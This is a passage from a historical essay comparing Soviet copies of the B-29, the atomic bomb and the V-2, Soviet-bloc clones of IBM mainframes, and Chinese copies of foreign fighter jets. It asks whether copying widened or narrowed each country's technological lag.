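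The bureau then built faster bombers whose wings and engines did not come from the B-29. The Tu-16, which had swept wings and two jet engines, first flew in April 1952 and entered service in 1954, three years after the B-47. The Tu-95 first flew in November 1952, seven months after the American B-52, and entered service in 1956, a year after it. It had swept wings and four turboprops (jet engines that drive propellers), so it was slower than the all-jet B-52, but it had the range to reach the United States and return. The Tu-95 kept the Tu-4's fuselage diameter, and engineers tested the Tu-16's jet engine and early versions of the Tu-95's turboprops on converted Tu-4s.

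### The atomic bomb

Soviet physicists were working on the atomic bomb before any spy helped them. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, the historian who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb*, describes an unpublished paper by Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton. By the time Germany invaded in June 1941, the two had calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kg of nuclear fuel. The invasion stopped their work. That October, a Soviet agent sent Moscow a secret British report that concluded a bomb was feasible within a few years. Nobody acted on it, because the German army was approaching the city and Beria suspected a trap.

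Igor Kurchatov took charge of a small project soon afterwards, which was still essentially laboratory work in May 1945. After Hiroshima, Stalin made it the state's first priority. By 1951 it involved more than 600,000 people, about half of them prospecting for or mining uranium, some as prison labourers. The Soviet Union had begun with almost no uranium supply. In 1945 its search teams found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and Khariton recalled Kurchatov saying that the find saved a year on the first experimental reactor.

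The most important spy was Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. He told the Soviets that some plutonium atoms split spontaneously, which they could not have measured because they had no samples. This rules out the simplest kind of bomb, in which a gun fires one piece of fuel into another, because the reaction would start too soon. He also described the alternative, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core from all sides. Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov copied this design because they were under pressure to be quick. The bomb exploded on 29 August 1949, 49 months after the first American test according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019).

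How much time the spies saved is a matter of judgement. According to the Carnegie Corporation (1995), Holloway believes they saved "months or even years". In his book he estimated that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb without them by 1951 or 1952, two to three years later than it did. FAS cites estimates of about two years. The 1951 date is also plausible because the Soviets needed the stolen plutonium design less once they had highly enriched uranium. Holloway says in the interview that they had none until that year, and that with an earlier supply they would have started with a uranium bomb of the simple gun type.

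Other historians and participants credit the spies with less. Michael Gordin, in *Red Cloud at Dawn*, doubts that they saved any time, because Soviet scientists checked the stolen data so laboriously, but he accepts that the data spared the scientists much uncertainty. Khariton and Smirnov (1993), in *The Khariton version*, rejected claims that intelligence officers rather than physicists were responsible for the bomb. Khariton had his own reputation to defend, as did the officers. Kurchatov had no such motive when he told a Communist Party official that espionage provided "very important guidelines for our research". American forecasts varied too widely to show how much time espionage saved. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes one from 1946 that put the first Soviet bomb around 1951, while the Nobel physicist Arthur Compton said in 1948 that he would not be surprised if it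 took until 1970.

The stolen design did not hold the physicists back for long. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *The Soviet Nuclear Weapons Program* (1997) reports that Beria barred certain improvements from the first bomb, and that the designers used some of them in the second, tested in September 1951. The second bomb yielded 38 kilotons, compared with 22 for the first. In October, a Tu-4 made the first Soviet air drop of an atomic bomb.

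The hydrogen bomb comes closer to a controlled comparison. In 1948 Fuchs passed on an American scheme for a weapon of unlimited power, and the Soviet leadership set up two groups to study hydrogen bombs. Zeldovich's group received the stolen scheme, but Igor Tamm's group, which included Andrei Sakharov, did not. The scheme relied on igniting liquid deuterium (a heavy form of hydrogen) and proved impractical for both the Americans and the Soviets. Sakharov instead proposed a bomb with alternating layers of fission and fusion fuel, and Holloway sees no evidence that intelligence played any part in the idea. The Soviets tested it in August 1953. Wellerstein and Geist, in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, write that no design has been more disparaged, yet it had 20 times the power of the Nagasaki bomb. The group without the stolen scheme therefore produced the weapon, though two groups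 are a very small sample.

Sakharov's design could not reach much beyond a megaton, and the Americans had tested a ten-megaton two-stage bomb in November 1952. The Soviets found the two-stage principle themselves in 1954 and tested it in November 1955. Holloway infers their independence from a letter that Kurchatov, Khariton and others sent to the Soviet leadership shortly before the test. They wrote that they did not know whether the Americans had the same idea, though the size of the American explosions made them think it likely. So the American tests helped by showing that such a bomb was possible.

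### The missile

Germany first tested the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile, in 1942. The economic historian Mark Harrison writes in *New postwar branches of defence industry (1)* (2000) that Soviet engineers had been working on military rockets since the 1920s. They flew a liquid-fuelled rocket in 1933, two years after the Germans, and led the world in small solid-fuelled rockets, which the Red Army fired in salvoes from trucks. But they had never tried to build a very large missile. Harrison thinks the Germans' special achievement was to show that such a missile could work.

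In 1945 the Red Army occupied much of the industry that had made the V-2, but Wernher von Braun and most of his leading engineers had gone to the Americans. The Soviets made do with the German specialists who remained. In 1946 they set up the Institute Nordhausen in Germany to reconstruct the missile, with Sergei Korolev as chief designer, as the engineer Boris Chertok recalls in *Rockets and People*. The copy, the R-1, first flew in 1948, six years after the V-2. German engineers whom the Soviets had settled on an island in Lake Seliger proposed a lighter missile that would have performed better, but the authorities rejected it, according to Zak in *R-1 rocket*.

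Korolev's bureau quickly moved beyond the V-2. The R-2 of 1949 had roughly twice the V-2's range, and the R-5 of 1953 doubled that. In August 1957 the R-7 flew an intercontinental distance, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The R-7 kept little of the V-2's design. It burned kerosene instead of the V-2's alcohol and had four boosters clustered around a central rocket.

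Germany, which originated the V-2, had dropped out of the race in 1945, so the Soviet Union is better compared with the United States, which had also taken V-2s and had acquired von Braun's team. The United States launched its first satellite in January 1958, nearly four months after Sputnik. Harrison attributes part of the Soviet lead to the bulk of Soviet bombs, which needed very powerful rockets, whereas the Americans made their bombs smaller and used lighter rockets. In his view both countries became locked into their choices, so the Americans struggled to lift heavy payloads into space and the Russians fell behind in nuclear weapons. Copying the V-2 did not cause this lock-in, which came from commitment to a design.

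Some of what the Soviets took from Germany proved to be of little use. By 1947 they had built a rocket-powered aircraft, the I-270, probably based on German designs, but they soon recognised that these designs had little future. Harrison also cites the historian Ulrich Albrecht's finding that Soviet copies usually failed unless engineers did serious research to adapt them to local conditions.

### Did copying help?

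In all three fields the Soviet lag was shorter after the copy than at the copy itself.

| Step | First elsewhere | Soviet Union | Soviet lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-29 and Tu-4, in service | June 1944 | mid-1949 | 5 years |
| B-47 and Tu-16, in service | 1951 | 1954 | 3 years |
| B-52 and Tu-95, in service | 1955 | 1956 | 1 year |
| Fission bomb, first test | July 1945 | August 1949 | 4 years |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb, first test | November 1952 | November 1955 | 3 years |
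| V-2 and R-1, first launch | 1942 | 1948 | 6 years |
| First satellite | January 1958 | October 1957 | none; almost 4 months ahead |

These figures rule out lock-in for the three weapons. They don't show that copying shortened the lag, because the Soviet Union had other advantages, most clearly the capacity it had before the copying began. Tupolev had built heavy bombers, Korolev had built rockets, and Zeldovich and Khariton had calculated the fuel for a bomb. Under Cohen and Levinthal's theory of absorptive capacity, such people should have been able to use what the spies and the army brought them. Harrison quotes the economic historian David Landes on the same point: "good innovators make good imitators." The Soviet police had done more visible damage to this capacity than copying did, arresting Tupolev in 1937 and Korolev in 1938 and holding both men prisoner for years.

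The Soviet state also spent more on these weapons than on almost anything else. It put 600,000 people on one project and 900 factories and institutes on one aircraft, which few recipients could do. Harrison notes that people sometimes call the defence industry the Soviet Union's only success story, which is a reason not to expect the same success from a copier with ordinary resources. A smaller programme might have had no one free to work on the next design while it was still copying the last one.

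The Soviets also soon ran out of things to copy. No B-47 landed at Vladivostok as B-29s had, Fuchs confessed to British investigators in 1950, and Germany had no successor to the V-2 to take. If the supply had continued, Soviet leaders might have kept ordering copies, since they trusted proven foreign designs more than their own engineers' proposals. In computing, by contrast, the Soviet bloc had new IBM models to copy for many years.

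## Soviet-bloc clones of IBM mainframes

From the late 1960s the Soviet Union and its allies copied mainframes made by the American firm IBM. Companies and governments used these large computers to keep records, plan production and do calculations. The programme was officially called the Unified System, or ES, but most Western writers call it Ryad, Russian for "row" or "series".

The Soviet Union started close behind the West. Its first stored-program electronic computer ran in 1951, two years after the first British one (Goodman 1979, *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*). Soviet planners then treated computers mainly as tools for scientists and engineers, while American firms sold them to businesses in large numbers. By January 1970, the Soviet Union had 5,500 working computers and the United States had 62,500, according to The Digital Antiquarian's *A Tale of the Mirror World, Part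 2*. The bloc was therefore already far behind before it copied its first IBM mainframe.

### Why System/360 was attractive

Every computer has an instruction set, the list of basic operations that its hardware can carry out. In the early 1960s most models had their own, so customers who outgrew one machine had to rewrite their programs for the next. IBM's System/360, announced in 1964, used a single instruction set for machines of very different sizes and prices. A railway could write a program for a small computer at a minor yard and run it unchanged on a larger one elsewhere, if that machine had enough memory.

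Incompatibility between computers was a worse problem for Soviet users. Manufacturers delivered the hardware and left customers to maintain it and write most of their own programs. Many customers altered their machines, so even owners of the same model often could not share programs. The one Soviet attempt at a compatible family, the Ural series of 1965, was hard to program and poorly suited to business data. Goodman doubts that the factories made more than 1,000 Ural machines.

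IBM and its customers had also spent billions of dollars on software for System/360, and a machine with the same instruction set could in principle run it. In September 1969 the mathematician Anatoly Dorodnitsyn told a Soviet state committee that the country's stock of software was at the level the United States had reached in about 1960.

Much of what the bloc needed was public. Soviet bookshops sold translated IBM manuals, and Eastern European countries bought some System/360 machines legally. But the bloc also collected IBM's proprietary documents and secretly acquired machines that Western governments had embargoed. Ryad was therefore unlicensed copying, but theft was only one source of information.

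### The decision of 1966 to 1969

In 1966 the ministry that made most Soviet computers ordered a study for a family of compatible machines, according to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*, by Victor Przhijalkovskiy, chief designer of the ES programme from 1977 to 1990. The ministry first turned to Sergei Lebedev's Moscow institute, which was finishing its own fast scientific computer, the BESM-6. Lebedev's staff were sceptical about System/360 and about software compatibility in general, and the ministry found their report unsatisfactory.

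In January 1967 a commission under Dorodnitsyn recommended IBM's architecture, meaning the instruction set, data formats and other features of a computer that a programmer has to know. Almost every organisation involved agreed, and none proposed an alternative. A month later the ministry put V. K. Levin's design bureau in charge of the preliminary project, and in January 1969 the chief designers of the allied countries adopted the IBM architecture too.

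Bashir Rameev, who had designed the Ural series and was now responsible for Ryad's software, reopened the question that summer. He wanted to follow a line of computers that the American firm RCA had developed and that ICL in Britain and Siemens in West Germany made under licence. Soviet institutes could get these machines, and the Europeans were willing to help with development. Holland reported in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Volume 4, No. 9* (1970) that ICL had sold the Soviet Union four such systems for nearly $5.7 million.

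Rameev's opponents answered that IBM's system was better developed and had better software, which they expected to obtain despite the embargo. They also argued that changing course would waste two years of drawings and international agreements. In December 1969 the minister chose IBM's system. Rameev left the project, as did Mikhail Sulim, the deputy minister who had supported him.

Both sides in this dispute wanted to copy a foreign design. Goodman names RCA as the first firm to adopt the System/360 architecture for its own machines, so the computer Rameev wanted to copy was related to IBM's. Levin, in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers*, thinks the systems were so similar that the choice between them mattered little.

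The choice may have mattered more for know-how. Under Rameev's plan, Soviet engineers could have questioned the people who built the machines, as the laser builders Collins studied had needed to do. Under the IBM plan, they had to work from documents and whatever hardware they could acquire. Levin replies that the government never provided the foreign currency for a licence in time, and that ICL and Siemens later fell behind IBM.

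Some people in the Soviet Union opposed copying IBM because they found it degrading. Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland joined the Ryad programme reluctantly because they held licences to make Western-style computers that would not be compatible with it. As a compromise, the programme also adopted a Hungarian and a Czechoslovak model that had little compatibility with the rest. East Germany was already following IBM on its own.

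Western observers thought the Soviet Union had decided earlier. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, wrote that a senior official of the Academy of Sciences had leaked the decision about ten years before, which would put it around 1964, the year IBM announced System/360. The dated steps in Przhijalkovskiy's account make early 1967 a more likely date.

### The programme in 1973

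Soviet planners meant to begin series production of the RYAD computers in 1970. By August 1973, according to the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973), the programme was at least three years late. The Soviet Union had reportedly built several dozen machines, and its allies several more. The planners seemed to have counted on 3,000 to 5,000 a year by 1975, but the CIA expected a few hundred.

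The main shortage was of integrated circuits, chips that each hold several transistors. Making even 3,000 of the simplest Ryads a year would take 50 to 60 million chips. The whole Soviet industry made 30 to 40 million in 1972, and the armed forces wanted many of those. The same 3,000 machines would need 10,000 magnetic disk units, and Soviet factories made almost none.

Dorodnitsyn estimated in 1967 that Ryad would cost 10 billion rubles, or $13.8 billion at the official exchange rate. IBM developed the original for about $5 billion. Soviet sources spoke of 300,000 people working on the programme, when the whole American computer industry employed about 172,000. These figures exaggerate the cost of development. The 10 billion rubles was a forecast made before most of the work began, and a Soviet planning official later explained that the 300,000 were factory technicians and workers, alongside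 20,000 scientists and engineers.

Prices are a better sign of trouble. An ES-1030, a medium-sized Ryad, cost about 900,000 rubles ($1.2 million at the official rate), while its rough IBM counterpart cost about $250,000. The ES-1030 also cost almost three times as much as the Minsk-32, the older Soviet computer it was supposed to replace. The CIA attributed the prices to small-scale production. Planners decided to keep making the obsolete Minsk-32 and triple its output by 1975.

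The CIA thought that secretly acquired IBM machines had probably helped Soviet engineers reach a working prototype sooner, but had not reduced the effort needed to get from the laboratory to mass production. The first Ryad, the ES-1020, passed its tests in 1971, but within two months of the first small batch it was back at the Minsk factory for redesign. The makers of the Tu-4 had moved from prototype to mass production on Stalin's orders, but no single authority controlled Ryad's scattered institutes and ministries.

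### What the clones had in common with IBM's machines

In 1973 the CIA called Ryad a direct copy of System/360. By the time of its *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980), it had concluded that no Ryad exactly matched any IBM model in its arithmetic and storage. Goodman had reached a similar view, and called the result "effective functional duplication". The machines shared IBM's instruction set and some of its connections to other equipment, but their internal electronics differed.

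Soviet engineers had to write their own microprograms for their System/360 clones. In most System/360 models, the hardware carries out each instruction as a series of smaller steps, stored in a special memory as a microprogram. IBM had fitted these steps to the speed of its own circuits, so its microprograms were practically useless on Soviet ones. The designers of the ES-1020 may have tried to use them first, which could explain why the early machines failed.

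The quality of the clones varied with the engineers who built them. Hungarian users tried and failed to run an IBM program on an ES-1020. The East German ES-1040 ran an unmodified IBM operating system, was somewhat faster than its IBM counterpart, and combined features found together in no single IBM model.

The Soviet ES-1050 had problems because its designers followed Western literature too closely. They used 12-layer circuit boards, which Western journals had praised. American designers rarely used more than four layers for similar circuits, because boards with more layers are more often faulty. The CIA suspected that the Soviet team had not noticed Western enthusiasm for such boards fading. Some ES-1050s still barely worked long after they were installed.

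Ryad's developers gained more from IBM's technical documents, both public and proprietary, than from studying IBM hardware. This is probably because a manual can describe an instruction set almost completely. A captured machine shows one way to implement the instruction set, using parts that the recipient may be unable to make. Tupolev, by contrast, needed a sample B-29 to copy the bomber, since no manual could have explained how to make its alloys and instruments.

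The bloc could copy IBM's operating systems more directly than its circuits, but Western experts judged that adapting them took about as long as IBM had needed to write them. Differences in hardware caused a great many small faults. Young programmers disliked the tedious work, and operators of the finished machines sometimes needed dictionaries because the commands were in English. Soviet programmers made no significant improvements to the software. The CIA attributed this partly to a shortage of competent programmers and partly to programmers not understanding why IBM had structured its systems as it had.

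That last finding is direct evidence for the worry that people who copy a technology miss the experience of making it. The programmers could run and repair IBM's system, but they had not made the decisions that produced it, so they were poorly prepared to write its successor.

### Seven years behind

The CIA put the bloc's general-purpose computer products about seven years behind the West in the mid-1970s. It forecast that in the late 1980s the bloc would be using computers comparable to Western models of the early 1970s, which suggests a lag of about fifteen years or more.

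The seven-year figure is the gap between new Ryad machines and new IBM machines. The fifteen-year figure is the age of the designs that customers would be using. If a recipient releases each machine seven years late and its customers keep it for seven more, they end up using a 14-year-old design, although the recipient has fallen no further behind. Western customers kept old machines too. Most of the apparent jump from seven years to fifteen therefore comes from the change of measure. The CIA also expected the gap between new IBM machines and their Ryad counterparts to widen, but it did not estimate by how much.

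The dates of successive products are the best check on whether the lag grew.

| Step | First in the West | Soviet bloc | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored-program computer, first working | 1949 | 1951 | 2 years |
| Transistor computers for business data, IBM 1400 and Ural series | 1960–61 | 1965 | 4 to 5 years |
| System/360 and first Ryad, first deliveries | 1965 | 1972 | 7 years |
| System/370 and second Ryad series, first models | 1970–71 | 1977–78 | 7 years |
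| Mainframes with large-scale logic chips | 1976 | after 1984 | more than 8 years |

The bloc's lag was already growing before Ryad, when it designed most of its own machines. The lag was longer under Ryad, but the first two Ryad series were about equally late, as we would expect from pure copying. The bloc also took longer to copy a family than IBM took to introduce the next one. The first ES-1020s reached customers in 1972, when IBM was already selling System/370, so they were a generation behind.

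Comparing the dates of first models understates how far the second Soviet series lagged behind IBM. System/370's main innovation was virtual memory, which lets a program treat disk storage as if it were part of main memory. The Soviet machines shipped in late 1979 still lacked the software for it. Measured by working virtual memory, the lag was already more than seven years.

The third series came out in 1983 and 1984. Its largest model, the ES-1066, ran at 5.5 million operations a second, according to the second part of Przhijalkovskiy's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*. The largest machine of the second series ran at about 1 million. An organisation with an ES-1066 in the late 1980s was probably better off than the CIA had forecast.

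The forecast was about right for many others. Between 1983 and 1988 Soviet customers bought 566 of the ES-1061, an improved model from the second series, and the third series still followed the architecture IBM introduced in 1970. Checking the forecast further would require a count of the machines in use.

### Components, service and commitment

The programme's own engineers deny that copying IBM caused the lag. Przhijalkovskiy blames the components, and cites the ES-1032, a Ryad that a Polish team designed in Wrocław outside the common plan. It had the same architecture as the other Ryads, but the team used American chips from Texas Instruments instead of the Soviet equivalents, which performed half as well. The team also used more advanced circuit boards and memory chips.

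| Model | Completed | Operations per second | Floor space | Power supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ES-1032 (Poland) | 1974 | 180,000 | 80 m² | 23 kVA |
| ES-1022 (Soviet Union) | 1975 | 80,000 | 108 m² | 25 kVA |
| ES-1033 (Soviet Union) | 1976 | 200,000 | 120 m² | 40 kVA |

The Polish machine's processor, memory and input-output channels fitted in one cabinet, while the Soviet models needed three. Soviet designers could not do the same because the military authorities forbade foreign components that had no Soviet equivalent. The comparison is good evidence that better chips made a better Ryad, but it does not show how a Soviet computer with its own instruction set would have performed with the same poor chips.

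Chip makers also had trouble despite copying. The Soviet chips in Ryad were imitations of a Texas Instruments series. The first published circuit diagrams were identical to the American ones, but production problems led the factories to add a transistor to later versions. Chips failed often because Soviet industry could not steadily supply the plastic that seals a chip's case. A computer took at least three years to design, and its chips were out of date by the time a customer received it.

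At the end of the 1970s Ryad's designers wanted large-scale chips, each with many logic circuits, for the third series. The chip makers objected for a long time because they would have to make several hundred types in small numbers and could earn nothing from it. The designers used older chips in the first machines of the series and postponed the large-scale ones. Przhijalkovskiy admits that this choice "programmed" a growing inferiority to Western computers. He attributes the growing lag of the 1980s to the way Soviet factories earned their money.

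Goodman puts more weight on service. Soviet planners rewarded factories for the number of processors they made, and dissatisfied customers could not go elsewhere. Repairs that took hours or days in the United States could take a year. An institute in Soviet Central Asia ran its ES-1020 without air conditioning for three years, and the machine went down from overheating. The institute's machines worked three hours a day instead of the expected fifteen. These problems were older than Ryad, which if anything improved matters by giving users common software and prompting the first serious attempt at a central repair service.

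Goodman also offers a reason why the Soviets kept waiting for IBM's next machine. American manufacturers learned from their customers what to build. Soviet manufacturers had no comparable source of information, so their planners watched what succeeded in the West. As a result, American customers may have influenced Soviet computers as much as Soviet customers did. On this view, copying made up for information the Soviet economy lacked, and stopping it would not have supplied that information.

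Committing to IBM's design did limit the bloc's later choices. By 1980 it had invested so heavily in Ryad factories, training and software that it would have to keep later machines compatible. Przhijalkovskiy reports that the third series was kept compatible with the first two because users' own programs were forecast to be worth 10 to 12 billion dollars by 1985. Meanwhile, IBM was moving parts of its operating system into secret microprograms, and the CIA expected the bloc to spy on IBM itself to keep up. Staying compatible could therefore make a recipient depend on further theft.

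The commitment did less harm than it might have, because System/360 was a sound foundation. IBM built System/370 on it, and about 85 per cent of mainframe users in the West worked with that architecture, so IBM's customers were as committed to it as the Soviet planners were.

### Soviet designs outside the programme

Critics of Ryad think it ruined a native school of computer design. *RYAD*, an internet forum post, calls the decision to copy IBM a tremendous blow to Soviet designers, who had to chase IBM from a weaker industrial base. Some of the record supports them. Rameev's Ural line ended, the allies had to put their own plans second, and by 1979 Ryads made up 72 per cent of Soviet computers.

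The best native machine was the BESM-6, which went into service in 1967. It was about ten times as fast as any other Soviet computer in series production. Goodman rates its processor as equal to the American Control Data 3600 and much less powerful than the Control Data 6600 of 1963 and 1964, while The Digital Antiquarian says that the fastest Control Data machines were only a little over twice as fast. The BESM-6 was a considerable achievement even by the lower estimate. But its memory was slow and its disk and tape equipment unreliable, and Ryad's engineers later complained of much the same problems.

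Factories kept making the BESM-6 until 1983, long after its components had become outdated. Soviet customers bought 454 of them in 16 years, fewer than the number of ES-1061s they bought in about six. An original design could therefore stagnate too, for many of the reasons that slowed the clones.

Lebedev's institute survived, stayed out of Ryad, and in the 1970s developed the Elbrus series of supercomputers, which the intergovernmental programme did not cover. Goodman, writing in 1979 from published sources, thought the first Elbrus was patterned on a machine by the American firm Burroughs. If he was right, even the institute that had resisted copying IBM was learning from an American design.

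Ryad's known production took up only a fraction of Soviet computer manufacturing, though much of the rest was secret. Ryad also did not put all the designers out of work. The Minsk team, which had built its own computers before it designed the ES-1020, went on designing processors, but for IBM's instruction set. The loss in system software is harder to judge. Copying removed any need for Soviet programmers to write their own, but Levin recalls that nobody in the country was seriously trying to in the 1960s, so there was little for Ryad to displace.

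### Companies that built IBM-compatible machines

If compatibility with IBM caused lag, it should also have held back the Western and Japanese companies that chose it. In the mid-1970s the American firm Amdahl and the Japanese firms Fujitsu and Hitachi began to make mainframes that ran System/370 software. Przhijalkovskiy points out that they had made the same decision as the Soviet ministry. From 1976 Amdahl and Fujitsu were selling fast machines with 100 logic circuits on a chip, when IBM had nothing comparable. The Digital Antiquarian gives a more modest assessment, describing Amdahl's machines as often almost as good as IBM's best and always cheaper. By either account, Amdahl was not seven years behind IBM.

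A company could thus follow IBM's instruction set and still lead IBM in electronics. The instruction set defines the operations a program can use, but engineers can carry them out with faster circuits. Ryad's designers were also free to do this, but they lacked the chips.

These firms had other advantages, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of compatibility. Gene Amdahl, the founder of Amdahl Corporation, had been the chief architect of System/360 at IBM and brought with him the knowledge that the bloc was trying to reconstruct from manuals. All three firms could buy the best equipment on the open market, and they had to win customers from IBM. Goodman judged the Japanese the most successful followers of IBM's architecture.

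Makers of compatible mainframes still had to wait for IBM to change its architecture, then change their own machines to match. The pressure showed in June 1982, when American prosecutors charged employees of Hitachi and Mitsubishi Electric with conspiring to take stolen IBM documents to Japan, after an FBI sting. Hitachi pleaded guilty the following year. It could already build competitive mainframes, but it wanted early knowledge of IBM's next one.

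## Chinese copies of foreign fighter aircraft

China has built fighters from foreign designs since the 1950s, longer than the Soviet bloc spent copying IBM computers. *Buy, Build, or Steal* (Saunders and Wiseman, 2011), a study for the US National Defense University, distinguishes purchase, domestic development and espionage, along with mixtures such as licensed production and reverse engineering. Most Chinese fighters came from a mixture of these methods.

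### From the MiG-19 to the J-8

The Soviet Union gave China its aircraft industry. Soviet advisers helped set up four main plants between 1952 and 1954, and the one at Shenyang flew a licensed MiG-17, the J-5, in July 1956. Moscow had supplied the manufacturing documents, 15 kits of parts and two finished aircraft to use as patterns, and the work went fairly smoothly.

China acquired manufacturing rights for the supersonic MiG-19 in 1957 but chose to make the tools and assemble the aircraft, which it called the J-6, without Soviet help. During the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign of forced industrialisation, factories abandoned the quality rules they had adopted from the Soviets. The J-6s they built between 1958 and 1961 were so bad that the air force never received them. A prototype finally met the standard for mass production in 1963. Quality fell again during the Cultural Revolution,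 which targeted engineers as "intellectuals", and by the early 1970s factories had to dismantle and rebuild hundreds of J-6s. China had the licence, the documents and an offer of help, so missing information was not the main problem.

Moscow licensed the MiG-21 to China in 1961 and sent three pattern aircraft and 20 kits, but defence cooperation ended before it had handed over all the documents. Shenyang reverse engineered what the documents left out. The Chinese version, the J-7, first flew in 1966, but the government approved it for serial production only in 1979, about twenty years after Soviet factories had begun making the original. The missing documents did force some original work, however. For an improved model, Chinese engineers had to design their own movable cone for the engine's air intake.

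Shenyang then modified the MiG-21's airframe to take two engines, creating the J-8, which appeared in 1969. A later version was still China's most sophisticated fighter in the late 1980s, although it was slower than the previous-generation Soviet MiG-23. Saunders and Wiseman judge that China's best aircraft of this period were effectively obsolete when they left the factory.

China's aircraft industry spent over two decades on one borrowed airframe, which it used for the J-7 and J-8. This looks like lock-in, but in the same years China also lost Soviet help, faced a Western embargo and went through two political upheavals. In 1971 the government ordered work on 27 new types of aircraft while the factories were still struggling to make the old ones. Even in the 1980s, manufacturers had little reason to improve, because the state paid them their costs plus 5 per cent and assigned projects through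 bargaining between ministries.

### The Su-27 and its descendants

When the Soviet Union collapsed, its aircraft makers needed customers. China received its first 12 Su-27 fighters in 1992, seven years after the Soviet air force began flying them. In 1996 Shenyang paid $2.7 billion for a licence to build 200 more. Michael Simonov, the head of the Sukhoi design bureau, negotiated the deal without Moscow's approval and presented it to the government afterwards.

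Shenyang assembled its first two J-11s so poorly that Russian technicians had to rebuild them. It completed only five in the first three years. By 2002 it was assembling them to a high standard, and by late 2004 it had delivered 95.

The licence reserved the engines, radar and avionics (the aircraft's electronics) for Russian suppliers. Shenyang broke this condition by developing its own versions of all three for a new model, the J-11B. Russia found out and cancelled the remaining 95 kits. Chinese industry sources said about 90 per cent of the J-11B's parts and subsystems were Chinese designs. This may be exaggerated, because from 2008 Russian authorities arrested several Chinese citizens for trying to smuggle out Su-27 spare parts.

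Breaking the licence also reduced China's access to Russian technology. Saunders and Wiseman report that from 2006 Russia refused to enter any substantial new agreement to transfer military aviation technology. But Russia kept selling the engines that China's fighters needed, and in 2015 it agreed to sell China 24 of its newer Su-35s.

China wanted an aircraft that could fly from a carrier, and around 2001 it bought a single prototype of the Su-33, the naval version of the Su-27, from Ukraine. Shenyang used it as the template for the J-15, which reportedly first flew in August 2009. Shenyang's engineers had no licence for the Su-33, but they had several years' experience building the closely related Su-27.

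Chinese engineers had trouble with the parts they could not understand by taking an aircraft apart. In The Diplomat, Gilli and Gilli wrote that the J-15's engines were so weak that it could take off from the carrier's short ramp only with half its fuel or half its missiles. Faults in its flight-control software had caused several fatal accidents, and the authorities had begun looking for a replacement for the J-15. Engineers can measure the shape of a captured wing, but they cannot tell from the outside why a flight computer reacts as it does.

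Meanwhile a factory in Chengdu developed its own fighter, the J-10, with help from Israeli engineers who had worked on Israel's cancelled Lavi fighter. The J-10 still used a Russian engine. In 2011 Saunders and Wiseman rated the J-10 and the J-11B as roughly equal to the fourth-generation fighters (the generation of the American F-15 and F-16) in advanced air forces. China thus reached about the same level by copying as by designing with foreign help, and needed Russian engines in both cases.

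### Stealth fighters and stolen files

Stealth aircraft have shapes and coatings that reflect little radar energy. The American F-22, the first stealth fighter built for air combat, entered service in 2005. The Aviationist's *Let’s Talk About Reports That China Used Stolen U.S. Military Technology* (2023) dates the start of work on China's counterpart, the J-20, to about 2006 or 2007. The Chinese air force chose Chengdu's proposal in 2008, and the aircraft first flew in 2011 and entered service in 2017.

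Much of the evidence of theft dates from the same years. According to Gilli and Gilli, Chinese hackers broke into Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and accessed about 50 terabytes of data, including designs of American stealth fighters. According to National Security Journal, a commentary site, a 2007 breach at Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-35, was one of three foreign sources for the J-20. China also obtained wreckage from an F-117, an older American stealth aircraft that crashed in Serbia in 1999.

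No published evidence shows how much of this material Chengdu used. The intrusions came early enough that they could have had a large influence, but some of the design thinking was older. *What a 19-Year-Old Study Tells Us About China’s J-20* (The Diplomat, 2022) draws on a Chinese study of advanced fighters written in 2003, four years before the first of them. The J-20 also has small wings near its nose, which neither the F-22 nor the F-35 has, so it is not a copy of either as the Tu-4 was of the B-29. James Anderson, a former senior Pentagon official, told Fox News that espionage had made the J-20 "more advanced than it otherwise would be". That is likely, but he did not say by how much.

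China's second stealth fighter, Shenyang's J-35, resembles the F-35 but has two engines instead of one. It grew out of a prototype that flew in 2012, six years after the F-35 first flew. China publicly showed the air force version in November 2024 and launched the naval version from its newest carrier in 2025. Many people call the J-35 a copy because of the resemblance, but the physics of radar reflection pushes designers towards similar shapes.

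The table gives approximate lags, and the dates do not all refer to the same milestone.

| Aircraft | How China obtained the technology | Original or nearest equivalent | Chinese aircraft | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J-6 | Licence, then production without Soviet help | MiG-19, in service 1955 | Approved for mass production 1963 | 8 years |
| J-7 | Licence with incomplete documents, then reverse engineering | MiG-21, in production 1959 | Approved for serial production 1979 | 20 years |
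| J-10 | Own design with Israeli help and bought engines | F-16, in service 1979 | In service by 2006 | up to 27 years |
| J-11B | Licence, then unlicensed copying | Su-27, in service 1985 | Prototypes about 2007 | 22 years |
| J-15 | One bought prototype, then unlicensed copying | Su-33, first flight 1987 | First flight 2009 | 22 years |
| J-20 | Own design, reportedly with hacked data | F-22, in service 2005 | In service 2017 | 12 years |
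| J-35 | Own design, possibly with hacked data | F-35, in service 2015 | Entering service 2025 | 10 years |

The lag grew for about forty years and then roughly halved. In 2011 Saunders and Wiseman expected the J-20 to become operational around 2020 and estimated that the industry as a whole was 15 to 20 years behind. The J-20 entered service about three years earlier than they expected, though Gilli and Gilli cite anonymous Chinese sources who admitted that the air force had rushed it into service with known gaps in its capabilities.

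### Why a jet engine resists copying

A fighter's turbofan engine draws in air through a fan, sends some of it around the engine's core and compresses the rest. It burns fuel in the compressed air, and the hot gas spins a turbine that drives the fan and the compressor. Hotter gas lets an engine of the same size produce more thrust. In modern engines the gas is hotter than the melting point of the turbine blades. To keep the blades from failing, manufacturers cast each one as a single crystal of nickel alloy, cool it with air through fine holes and coat it with ceramic.

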